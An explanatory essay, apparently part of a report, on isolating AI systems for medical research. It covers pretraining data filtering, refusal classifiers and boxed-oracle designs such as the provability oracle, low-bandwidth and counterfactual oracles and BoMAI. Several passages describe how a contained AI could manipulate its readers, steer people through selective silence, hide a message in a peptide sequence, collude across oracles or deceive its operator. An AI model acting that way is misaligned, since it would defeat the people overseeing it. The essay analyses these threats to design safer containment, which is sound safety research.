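Outsiders can't tell from the result alone whether the discovery is new. They would also need to know what was in the training data and what instructions the agents received, and Anthropic did not publish the exact prompts. If the system had learned only from a public database of DNA sequences, anyone could check whether the database contained the answer. Developers of science-only systems can therefore show more easily that a discovery is new, an advantage that has nothing to do with manipulation.

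But such a system probably couldn't have carried out the same search. The DNA came from the ocean, soil and other habitats, so it contained no information about people, and a science-only model could have found repeats in it. However, the instruction was to find something interesting, and what counts as interesting depends on which enzymes biologists already understand and on their knowing that repeats beside a gene led to CRISPR. People would have had to write a precise rule for what counted, and a rule specifying repeats beside a reverse transcriptase would already contain most of the discovery.

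### Have general systems overtaken science-only ones?

Specialised models are still the natural choice for some stages of research, such as predicting a protein's shape or how a molecule sits in the protein's pocket. A general system can run them as tools, much as Claude runs ordinary software for single-cell analysis. Insilico Medicine says that its new foundation models, large models trained for many tasks, beat other models and its own internal tools on drug discovery benchmarks that the company wrote itself. If its results hold up, specialised tools may lose their lead at these stages too.

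General systems have a clear advantage in work that connects one stage to the next. Choosing a target means combining tissue data with decades of papers, and planning an experiment means knowing what other laboratories tried. A science-only system can't use those papers or learn what other laboratories tried unless people first turn that information into data. Almost no science-only systems compete with general ones on trial documents and protocols.

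Neither kind of system has made the trials themselves much shorter, which affects how much a laboratory loses if it keeps to science-only tools and has people do the rest. Rentosertib took 30 months from the start of target discovery to the end of its first tests in people, and the final trial and approval should take at least another 36, for a total of at least 66 months without counting Phase II. If people spend two months on an analysis that agents could do in a day, and ten weeks on documents that a language model could draft in minutes, they add a little over four months, or 6% to 7% of those 66 months.

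For one drug, then, the restriction adds surprisingly little time. It matters more for a company that wants to look at a thousand possible targets and can't hire enough biologists to do it. Performance competitiveness in medicine depends much more on whether AI picks the right protein than on how quickly it writes, because a wrong target usually means that years of trials end in failure. The restriction could therefore matter even more if general models turn out to choose better targets, but there isn't good evidence of this so far.

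### Can a system learn science without people?

Garrabrant hoped for something more ambitious than AlphaFold. In his 2021 conversation with Shah, he suggested that developers might train a very capable system to do science without any models of humans, and that this might be both safer and enough to protect the world from other AI. He thought this was probable enough to deserve a lot of attention, though he didn't claim that all of it was likely. He wanted to know whether superhuman scientific work is possible without people.

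Shah answered that this is almost certainly possible for some tasks, citing AlphaFold. But he would have bet against training a system to reason well about science in general this way, because copying people seemed far easier to him than the evolutionary search the system would otherwise need.

Garrabrant replied that developers could still build in some general principles of good decision-making, so the system wouldn't start from nothing. He wasn't worried that such principles would reveal much about the people who wrote them. He also doubted that the way humans actually make decisions is much more useful than their ideas about how to make them well. Shah agreed that principles would help a bit. He thought every piece of good reasoning that developers supply speeds up the search, and that learning directly from people supplies the most.

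The best evidence for Garrabrant's view comes from games. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system from 2017, became stronger than any human at the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Garrabrant imagined similar training for mathematics, and perhaps for physics questions that people could express mathematically. In the discussion afterwards, Donald Hobson pointed out that such methods work on problems that a computer with unlimited power could solve by trying every possibility.

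Medicine mostly lacks the immediate feedback that self-play relies on. A Go program can play millions of games and get the result of each one immediately. Researchers tested rentosertib in a trial of 71 patients over 12 weeks and still don't know whether it helps. An accurate simulated patient would remove this bottleneck, but building one would require most of the biology that the system was supposed to discover. Self-play could make a system very good at chemistry problems with exact answers, but it can't determine which of two plausible explanations for lung scarring is correct.

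Garrabrant suspected that without the field of AI safety, developers would have stayed closer to his approach and just trained systems to solve problems. Shah thought they would have turned to human feedback anyway, because it is much easier than writing down a precise objective, and Garrabrant conceded that Shah was probably right. Events since 2021 mainly support Shah. The general systems that laboratories now use were all first trained on enormous amounts of human text.

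Developers now improve the reasoning of language models by rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming, an approach that fits Garrabrant's hope better. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its R1-Zero model had learned to reason at length this way, without human-written examples of reasoning in that stage of its training. A model can evidently learn a great deal from feedback on its results, without demonstrations. But DeepSeek started from a model that had already learned from human writing, and nobody knows how much of the later reasoning depended on that.

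To test whether scientific data alone can produce broad ability, someone would have to train a large model on equations, code, molecules and measurements, without ordinary prose, and then reward it for correct answers. The model would have to do well on problems unlike its training data, since AlphaFold has already shown that narrow success is possible. Companies have little reason to pay for this while human text is available and works better, so Shah's forecast could come true in practice even if Garrabrant is right about what is possible.

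## Removing selected knowledge from a general system

Human text makes models more capable, but developers don't have to use all of it. Before training a model, they can use data filtering to remove subjects it shouldn't learn, while keeping the papers and manuals that make a general model useful. If this worked for knowledge of people, a laboratory could have a system that reads journals and drafts protocols but knows little about how to influence its readers. Researchers have mostly tried filtering on a much narrower subject, the biology that could help someone make a weapon.

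### How developers filter training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) first had to define the subject they wanted to remove. They used WMDP-Bio, a public collection of multiple-choice biology questions that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work. It comes with 24,453 scientific papers that contain such knowledge and 66,360 general biology papers. In practice, the subject was whatever distinguished the first set of papers from the second.

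A language model read papers from the first pile and listed their specialised terms. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, says in its summary, *Deep Ignorance*, that the final list had about 6,000 terms and that the researchers searched more than 400 million documents for them. About 92% of documents in the main training data contained fewer than two of the terms, and the researchers kept these without further checks.

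Keywords can't distinguish a virology paper from a news story about an epidemic, so the researchers also trained a classifier, a small model that sorts documents, on nearly 200,000 examples. It estimates the probability that each flagged document contains the unwanted knowledge, and the researchers remove every document above a cut-off. A lower cut-off removes more of the unwanted knowledge, but also more harmless text that resembles it.

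They then trained several models from scratch, one on all the data and the others on filtered versions. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on the same amount of text. Any large difference in the models' knowledge should therefore come from the filter. Filtering increased the computation needed by less than 1%.

### What the filtered models knew

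O'Brien and colleagues compared a strong filter, which removed every document the keywords flagged, with a weak one, which used the classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the last stage of training. Both removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage. The multiple-choice test below leaves out questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In the completion test, the researchers give the model one answer at a time and check which one it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing would score 25% on either test. The last column shows scores on a broad exam in 57 subjects.

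| Filter | Last-stage documents removed | Removed subject, multiple choice | Removed subject, completion | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Both filtered models scored close to chance on the completion test, and the weak filter caused almost no loss of general knowledge. The multiple-choice results are less impressive, though some of the remaining score may come from good guessing. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the original set of questions.

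Anthropic ran a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, had a classifier score every document and replaced the ones they removed with others from a larger pool. Accuracy on questions about the removed subject fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only knowledge above the 25% that guessing would earn:

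(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.67

Two-thirds of the measured knowledge remained. Anthropic found no significant drop in its tests of prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge. With stricter cut-offs, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology. Anthropic described the model's size only as "medium" and did not say what share of the data it removed.

By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter removed about half of the knowledge tested by the multiple-choice questions. The comparison is rough because the questions and models differed. Neither unfiltered model had strong knowledge of the subject, so the experiments don't show how much a filter would remove from a model that did.

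### The medical papers that went with it

The filters also removed a good deal of ordinary medicine. In random samples of what the weak filter had discarded, O'Brien and colleagues found a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients, and an article about immune cells that attack transplanted lungs. The filter had also discarded a Wikipedia entry on combining antibiotics, a report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, and an entry on a cancelled basketball tournament. The researchers think their filters probably made many such mistakes, but they did not measure how many.

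Losing a few thousand papers on transplants would barely change a model's score on a broad exam, but it might matter much more to a group looking for a lung drug. Better classifiers could avoid filtering out the basketball tournament and probably the transplant article, but even a perfect filter would remove some useful knowledge. For example, WMDP-Bio includes questions about viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells), which gene therapy depends on heavily.

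### Removing medicine and keeping biology

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data to try to produce models that knew biology but no medicine. Their models, with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, were too small for useful tests of dangerous abilities, so the researchers chose a harmless subject to remove and a closely related one to preserve.

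The study compared a filter that removed whole documents with one that hid only medical tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads. A token filter can keep most of a farming article that mentions an infection in one sentence. It has to use context to tell whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program.

The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. The token filter slightly reduced scores in biology and did not affect other subjects. When asked about common health problems, one model answered that bone cysts were "a type of bacteria". The largest model trained with medical tokens hidden did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. For whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both filters worked better on larger models.

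These models had plenty of biological knowledge but did not work out medicine from it. This suggests that two related subjects can be separated, but it also weakens the hope that a medical system could infer what its makers withhold. The models were tiny by current standards, however, and a much more capable one might infer more.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers about the removed subject. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but they did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. EleutherAI suggests that a small gap remained because the best answers combine what a model has learned with what it is reading.

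This is a weakness for a company worried about misuse, but it could also let one model serve two groups of users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep the removed knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. A vetted virologist would get help with virology, while the public would get a model that had never learned it.

A hospital could isolate an AI in the same way, by starting with a system that knows little about patients and supplying only the facts each task requires. People would then decide each time what information the system receives. It is unclear how useful this would be, because a model that can look up an answer in an unfamiliar subject can't necessarily do research in it. The researchers designed their questions to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, whereas a scientist choosing a drug target may have to weigh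 hundreds of papers that disagree.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2, a model of DNA built by the Arc Institute and its partners, shows what a working scientific tool loses when some knowledge is excluded. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report training its largest version, which has 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The model learns which sequences are likely in nature. A mutation that makes a sequence much less likely is often harmful, because evolution tends to eliminate harmful mutations.

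For safety, the developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals and plants) out of Evo 2's training data. When they checked whether the exclusion had worked, Evo 2 was competitive with leading protein models at predicting how mutations affect human and bacterial proteins, but its scores for proteins from viruses that infect humans did not correlate with the measured effects. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an update published a year after the preprint, adds that the model's output for proteins from disease-causing viruses was "effectively random".

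The loss is more confined to the targeted knowledge than in the language models, probably because the data to remove is easier to identify. A virus has a known host, so developers can delete its genome without using a classifier to determine what the text is about. News stories and novels can contain knowledge about a virus, but they rarely contain its full genetic sequence.

Removing knowledge of viruses from a general model hurts vaccine researchers most. A vaccine prepares the immune system for a viral protein in its present form, so its makers want to know how that protein may change. *Decoding viral protein sequences by large language models*, a review, reports that models tuned on viral sequences predict such changes far better than traditional methods. LucaVirus, a model trained on viruses, learned from early variants of the Covid virus and then predicted how strongly later variants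 would bind to human cells. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* reports a correlation of 0.93 between these predictions and laboratory measurements, or 0.87 when the model received genetic sequences instead of protein sequences. Even the lower correlation was higher than that of the smaller version of Evo 2. The models also differ in design, so the viruses missing from Evo 2's training data may not explain the whole gap.

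Excluding viruses from training data similarly limits antiviral research. Ideally, a drug targets a part of the virus that can't change without crippling it, which makes resistance harder to develop. Evo 2's mutation scores could help researchers look for such parts in bacteria, but not in the viruses excluded from its training data. A wider exclusion could also affect drug safety, since an AI system with no information about human viruses would be no better than the rodent tests at revealing natalizumab's side effect.

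Other medical work continues as before. Evo 2's training data included viruses that infect only bacteria, and Arc Institute's researchers used the model to design new ones that might one day treat resistant infections. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 worked. Another group used Evo 2 to score variants of a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. The missing knowledge might not matter to a company working on lung scarring, but a vaccine group would need another model.

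### Keeping the knowledge and blocking answers

Developers can instead leave a subject in the model and block risky answers, either by training the model to refuse or by having a separate classifier check each question and reply. A vaccine researcher loses nothing when the block works as intended, and a provider can lift it for vetted users without training a second model. But the knowledge is still in the model, and Rathi and Radford, like O'Brien and colleagues, point out that such blocks often fail against determined users.

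Blocks also stop legitimate questions. Anthropic tested a classifier for nuclear risks on hundreds of artificial prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and the NNSA, a US government agency, confirmed that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Such a test can reveal obvious errors, but it is a poor guide to how many real users a block would turn away, because dangerous questions are much rarer in ordinary use than in a test set.

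Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a classifier blocks 95% of dangerous biology questions and only 0.5% of legitimate ones. In a test with 500 of each, it would block 475 dangerous questions and two or three legitimate ones. Now suppose that users ask a million biology questions, and 100 are dangerous. The classifier blocks

100 × 0.95 = 95 dangerous questions

999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 legitimate questions

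About 98% of the people the block on dangerous biology turns away have done nothing wrong, and they are unlikely to be a random sample of users. Someone developing a vaccine may trigger it every day, while someone asking about arthritis rarely will. This is the strongest practical argument for vetting researchers, although vetting takes time and tends to favour people at well-known institutions.

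Even after filtering, developers may still want a model to decline questions about the removed subject instead of inventing answers. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with medical tokens hidden refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

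Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model had an easy task because it only had to separate words it had learned from words it hadn't. Not having learned medical words also made it worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. A provider that filtered out both fields could teach the model to refuse medical questions in general, but would struggle to make it answer a neurologist's questions and refuse everyone else's.

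Blocking also does little about the danger that isolation is meant to reduce. It can stop a person from getting dangerous knowledge out of a model, but it doesn't stop the model from using its knowledge of people when it answers a question about lung cells. To make the model less able to do this, developers would have to remove that knowledge.

### Why knowledge of people is harder to remove

Even a crude filter for weapons biology left more than 90% of the documents in place, but nearly all of them contain knowledge of people. Physics textbooks include explanations of points that students are likely to misunderstand, and laboratory protocols include warnings about steps that tired people skip. Filtering all of this out would leave little besides equations, molecules and measurements, which is roughly the training data for Hubinger's STEM AI, so the developers would lose the general system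 they were trying to make safer.

A less thorough filter may not achieve much. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some basic French when an earlier team trained it on English documents containing occasional French. Human behaviour appears in ordinary text far more often than French did in those documents. A token filter could remove smaller pieces of text, but someone would have to decide which words are about minds in a sentence such as "patients stopped taking the pills".

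Even harmful knowledge about weapons was hard to define for filtering. Chen and colleagues' best classifier on artificial documents was a large model given a written description of harmful content. When they added it as a second check on real training data, filtering slightly increased the trained model's harmful knowledge instead of reducing it. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones, and that labelled examples convey the idea of harm better than a description does. Labelled examples of text that teaches a model how people judge things would be much harder to collect.

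O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Earlier researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. The ability to predict people seems closer to a broad tendency, since a model can learn it from almost any conversation, so filtering may not remove it.

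Some knowledge of people is precise, so developers could remove research on sales technique or interrogation much as they remove virology. But in the political persuasion experiments, facts and evidence worked better than psychological techniques, so removing the literature on those techniques might leave the more effective method in place.

Removing a model's understanding of people would probably make it worse at following instructions, because it relies on that understanding to interpret vague requests. Developers can remove weapons-related knowledge, such as facts about viruses, without causing this problem.

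Evo 2 is a large model that avoids the conflict because it never learned from human language, so its training included almost no knowledge of minds. It still has at least one ability that researchers had associated with language. Arc Institute describes a study by Breslow and colleagues in which Evo 2 picked up patterns from examples in its prompt better than language models of similar size. This gives some support to Garrabrant's hope that broad abilities can develop without human text. But Evo 2 reads and writes only DNA, so researchers must first turn their questions into DNA sequences.

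Removing a narrower set of knowledge looks more practical for a general model. Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe how an AI could deceive its overseers or cheat in training. A laboratory could also remove details of its own checks, such as who reviews the system's designs and which tests they run. Filtering seems to work best on precise facts like these, which appear in a small number of documents. The model would keep its general knowledge of people but have less information about the reviewers it has to satisfy, which would help keep their audit independent. This protection would weaken if someone pasted the reviewers' checklist into a prompt.

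## Restricting what an isolated system may answer

Even without the reviewers' checklist, a system still has general knowledge of the people who read its answers. If designers can't remove that knowledge, they can limit how the system uses it by restricting the answers it may give. Chalmers pointed out that any system people observe lets some information out. We can calculate roughly how much information a system must let out to specify a drug, and the amount is surprisingly small.

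### One bit about a theorem

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* uses an imagined conversation between Alice and Bob to arrive at the smallest possible answer. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, which sounds safe to her. Bob replies that its makers would still have to give it the stable goal of doing nothing else, and that this goal is hard to define. He adds that an AI that could act in the world might protect people from other dangerous AIs, and he wouldn't give that up for an oracle that is only 0.01% safer.

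Alice puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob points out that it can still manipulate whoever reads its answers. She then withholds all information about humans, but Bob thinks the AI could deduce a lot about them from its own code. She limits its answers to a few bits and controls their timing, since a delay can also carry a message.

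Alice would use those few bits to ask which of two policies is more likely to get the world safely past the dangers of AI. Bob objects that a hostile system could pick whichever answer leads to another hostile AI. A single bit can do great harm if people act on it and can't check it.

Alice's last version is the provability oracle, which reports only whether a theorem has a proof. People choose the theorem in advance, and thermite destroys the program that checks the AI's proof as soon as it outputs a 1 or a 0. Bob agrees that this might actually work, but says it is now useless. Alice answers that it could take mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. Bob works at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Most of the effort there goes into thinking up theorems, so he estimates that the box would have put his field a week or a month ahead.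 He would be very worried if the AI also suggested the theorems, because it could then influence how people design later AIs.

Yudkowsky concludes that people misjudge how much safety a restriction provides, and that an AI limited enough to be safe often has no "obvious use". He advises anyone who proposes a restricted AI to say exactly what it is for.

### Uses for a proof oracle

One reply on Arbital's page compares the box to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any combination of yes-or-no choices meets a list of conditions. Another points out that people can recover the combination itself by asking whether there is a solution that starts with 1, then whether there is one that starts with 0, and continuing digit by digit. A series of one-bit answers can therefore provide a complete design, including one for a drug, if somebody can state the conditions mathematically.

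According to the same reply, an AI that sometimes declines to answer can still steer people. Suppose 4,096 designs meet the conditions. The AI can't get a false proof past the checker, so every "yes" it gives is true, but it can stay silent about any branch it wants people to abandon. It could lead them to whichever of the 4,096 designs it preferred, which amounts to 12 bits of choice.

*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* proposes 20 uses, none of them medical, for a less restricted oracle that also translates informal questions into formal ones and summarises its proofs. The uses include encryption that no future AI could break, the best possible chip design, and a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest". Commenters doubted that most of them could be put into formal terms, and one said the hard part of beating the stock market would be finding the right theorem.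 The list's author accepted that perhaps only two or three were practical with the systems likely to exist in the near future, but insisted that the number wasn't zero.

Some medical problems can also be posed as requests for a proof. Engineers could ask for a proof that the software in an insulin pump never exceeds a set dose, whatever buttons the patient presses. They could also ask for a dosing schedule that keeps a drug's level between two limits, although the proof would only cover the equations they used to describe the body. There is no mathematical proof that a compound slows scarring in the lungs, because the axioms of mathematics don't determine what lungs do.

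### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Something close to the machine in Bob's thought experiment, which proves hard theorems, now exists. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding them at about $2,000. The company also translated the proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step. Lean users mark an unproved step with the word "sorry", and Quartz (2026) reports that the word does not appear in the ten proofs.

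A much larger release followed on 6 October. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and nearly every one came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt.

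This time most of the work had not been checked by machine. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also affected the other two, and revised 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

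Readers can accept a Lean proof without trusting the model, but they have to judge the other manuscripts themselves. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and is mainly concerned about those without a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect that the model generated some of the questions itself, because they seem too specialised for anyone at the company to have come up with. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model was already choosing theorems, which Bob thought too dangerous.

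Even a complete Lean proof doesn't verify the explanation published with it. In September, OpenAI announced that a model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But the computer had not checked the argument that readers learned from the paper. Similarly, a medical team that received a verified result with a persuasive explanation could not assume that the explanation had been verified too.

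### Why checking a drug is different

A checker can verify a proof regardless of who wrote it, because every step must follow fixed rules and the proof contains all the information needed to check it. A hostile author can use a verified proof to mislead people only if the checker has a bug or they asked about the wrong theorem.

A drug's formula doesn't show why the drug works, because that depends on cells, livers and other medicines, which nobody can fully describe. A laboratory can measure binding without trusting the drug's designer, but researchers can learn most of the drug's other effects only by giving it to people. This can take much longer than checking a proof. OpenAI formalised and verified its Navier–Stokes solution in 17 hours, according to Mint, while the Phase III trial of rentosertib will treat patients for 52 weeks. Testing a bad drug can also injure the people who take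 it, whereas checking a false proof only wastes some computing time.

Passing a trial also guarantees much less than passing a proof checker. Suppose a compound causes fatal liver failure in one patient in 1,000. Even if all 320 patients planned for the rentosertib trial took it, the chance of seeing no case would be

0.999^320 ≈ 0.73

A larger trial would reduce this number but could never bring it to zero, and no trial detects a harm that appears after it ends. Because people can't fully check a drug after the system suggests it, it matters more which answers they allow the system to give.

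### How many bits a drug takes

If chemists draw up a list of 1,024 compounds and ask a system to choose one, its answer carries 10 bits, since 2^10 = 1,024. An answer carries far more if the system can design the molecule freely. Suppose it designs a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, with 30 positions. Each position can hold any of 20 amino acids, so there are

20^30 ≈ 1.07 × 10^39

possible peptides, and naming one of them takes

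30 × log₂(20) ≈ 30 × 4.32 ≈ 130 bits

The table compares these answers with others, counting text at eight bits per character and 3,000 characters per page. The last row gives the length of another OpenAI proof, about the equations of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company is keeping this proof private while a committee of physicists studies it.

| Answer | Bits |
|---|---|
| Whether a theorem has a proof | 1 |
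| One compound from a list of 1,024 | 10 |
| One compound from a list of a billion | 30 |
| A free peptide of 30 amino acids | 130 |
| One page of text | 24,000 |
| A proof of 1,147 pages | about 28 million |

Even the peptide, at 130 bits, takes up less than 1% of a page, or about 16 characters of ordinary text. AI systems lost their lead over coached debaters when they had to send short, slow messages of about 50 words. Biochemists write each amino acid as a letter, so a system could in principle send a peptide that begins PLEASELETMELEAVE, but a message that short is unlikely to persuade anyone.

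The greater danger is that the molecule itself could be harmful. If the system must choose from a list of 1,024 compounds, chemists can examine them all beforehand and remove the ones they know to be poisonous. A hostile system can then do no worse than name the most harmful compound they missed. But nobody can examine 10^39 peptides, so a system that knew enough biology could choose one that looks excellent in laboratory tests and damages the liver two years later.

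A limit on each answer doesn't limit the total information released over a whole project. Thirteen answers of 10 bits carry as much information as one freely chosen peptide. Drug designers usually need many rounds, as Insilico Medicine did when its first compounds broke down too quickly.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed two oracles that should remain safe under very pessimistic assumptions. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that escape would earn it the highest possible reward, and that at least one answer it could give would get it released. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle would give that answer.

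Their low-bandwidth oracle can't, because it has to choose from a list of answers that people believe to be safe. If its users want more general answers, they estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. The oracle then earns a reward for how well its choice turns out. For a list of N options where the chosen one turns out to be the r-th best, the reward can be

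R = (N − r) / (N − 1)

With 1,024 compounds, the oracle earns 1 for choosing the best, 0 for the worst and about 0.90 for the 100th best. But a laboratory would have to test every compound to rank them. Armstrong and O'Rourke have a cheaper method for a similar problem, choosing which research project to fund. People fund the oracle's choice and a random one from the list, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice does. A laboratory could likewise test the oracle's compound against a random one, but most compounds fail, so beating a random one is weak evidence of a good choice.

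The reward must depend on only one answer, because an oracle that also cared about later rewards could give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Two oracles could do the same. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe only if they can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. Otherwise, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

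A laboratory cannot test a compound if it has only half of the compound's number on a list. Chemists might get round this by sorting the list into 32 families of 32 related compounds. One oracle would name a family, and the laboratory would test a few of its members to decide that oracle's reward. Another oracle would then pick a compound from the family. This approach depends on good compounds being related to other good compounds, which is often a reasonable guess in chemistry but not always true.

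The main weakness of the low-bandwidth oracle for medicine is that it can't invent a molecule, so somebody has to put a good compound on the list first. It can still save a laboratory years of testing. Its safety also depends on people's estimate of how long a dangerous message has to be, and nobody has a good way to estimate that for a system much more intelligent than they are.

### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

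Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give long answers. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero as soon as it has answered, and only then do people read what it wrote. Occasionally, at random, the answer is erased before anyone sees it. An automatic system then waits to see what really happens and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

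where o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value, S is a score for accuracy, and I is 1 if the answer was erased and 0 if it wasn't. The oracle earns nothing when people read its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. It can earn a reward only by being accurate in the cases where nobody is listening.

The score has to make honesty the best policy, and −(F − o)² does. Suppose the oracle thinks a treatment has a 30% chance of working, and F will be 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. If the oracle answers 0.3, its expected score is

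−(0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²) = −0.21

If it answers 1, it can expect −0.7, and if it answers 0, it can expect −0.3. No other answer does better than 0.3.

Armstrong and O'Rourke use a medical treatment as an example of a question that needs care. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if people really test the treatment whenever its answer is erased. Suppose a company asks about 1,000 treatments and erases 1% of the answers. It then has to run about ten trials without seeing the forecasts, and it may not ask a second oracle about those treatments. In return, it can read about 990 forecasts immediately, which is well worth it if the oracle is already accurate.

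They also trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. The predictions were partly self-fulfilling because people believed them, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. The network learned to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, so its error fell to zero for unread answers but not for published ones. This could be useful for predicting how well a painkiller works, because patients who hear that an AI expects a drug to work may report less pain, and the oracle's forecast would leave that effect out.

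The design suits forecasts much better than inventions. A machine would have to make and test a new molecule to score it after an erasure, so the erased answer would still affect the world. The oracle also learns only from erased answers, and scoring each one can take years in medicine.

### A sealed room with the researcher inside

A third way to remove the incentive to manipulate people is to end all rewards before the system's answers can affect the outside world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. As soon as anyone presses the button to open the door, the episode ends and any remaining rewards are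 zero.

BoMAI tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode. It could perhaps persuade the operator to do something in the outside world, but by then the door would be open and the rewards fixed, so power outside the room is useless to it. Cohen and colleagues therefore don't need to keep it ignorant of people, and they expect an advanced agent to infer that the outside world exists.

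The setup has a loophole because the computer stores the rewards as numbers, and the agent might consider whether an operator it had tricked could later change them. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. They assume that a model that tracks the outside world while the door is shut needs more memory than one that tracks only the room. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's starting weight by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is 1/2, a model that needs 10 extra cells starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. They prove that, if their assumption about memory is correct, the probability that the agent eventually settles on a harmless model approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

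They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes takes over its decisions, and they expect it to do far better. In one of their examples, if the operator supplies enough data relevant to cancer, the agent should learn to predict the effects of treatments and could propose groundbreaking research, even if the mentor knows little about the disease.

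The agent's reward, however, depends on whether its proposal convinces the operator, so it could gain by deceiving them. Cohen and colleagues accept this, and suggest that when a proposal turns out to be wrong, a better-informed team can go in and ask for the strongest argument against the next one. They don't consider such deception dangerous, because people can keep adjusting the system until it works, but they are thinking of dangers to humanity as a whole. In medicine, people might discover the mistake only because patients had died.

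Medical researchers can't fix this by basing the reward on a trial, because the trial happens after the door opens. To reward the agent for lung function after a year of treatment, the researchers would have to spend that year in the room with the patients. The agent could learn from the trial results in a later episode, but its incentive would still be to convince whoever is in the room. Quick laboratory tests are more promising, since the operator could have a machine that measures binding in the room.

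Nobody can build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times over. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable". The guarantee also applies only eventually, and they offer informal reasons for optimism about the period before that.

### Reading a model instead of asking it

All of these systems give answers, so their designers must consider what purpose an answer might serve. In his 2020 survey of safety proposals, Hubinger describes microscope AI, a design that gives no answers. Developers train a model to predict a set of data, then use transparency tools to find out what it has learned. People use that knowledge to make their own decisions. The idea came from the researcher Chris Olah, who compared looking inside a neural network to looking through a telescope, because people learn about the data as well as the network.

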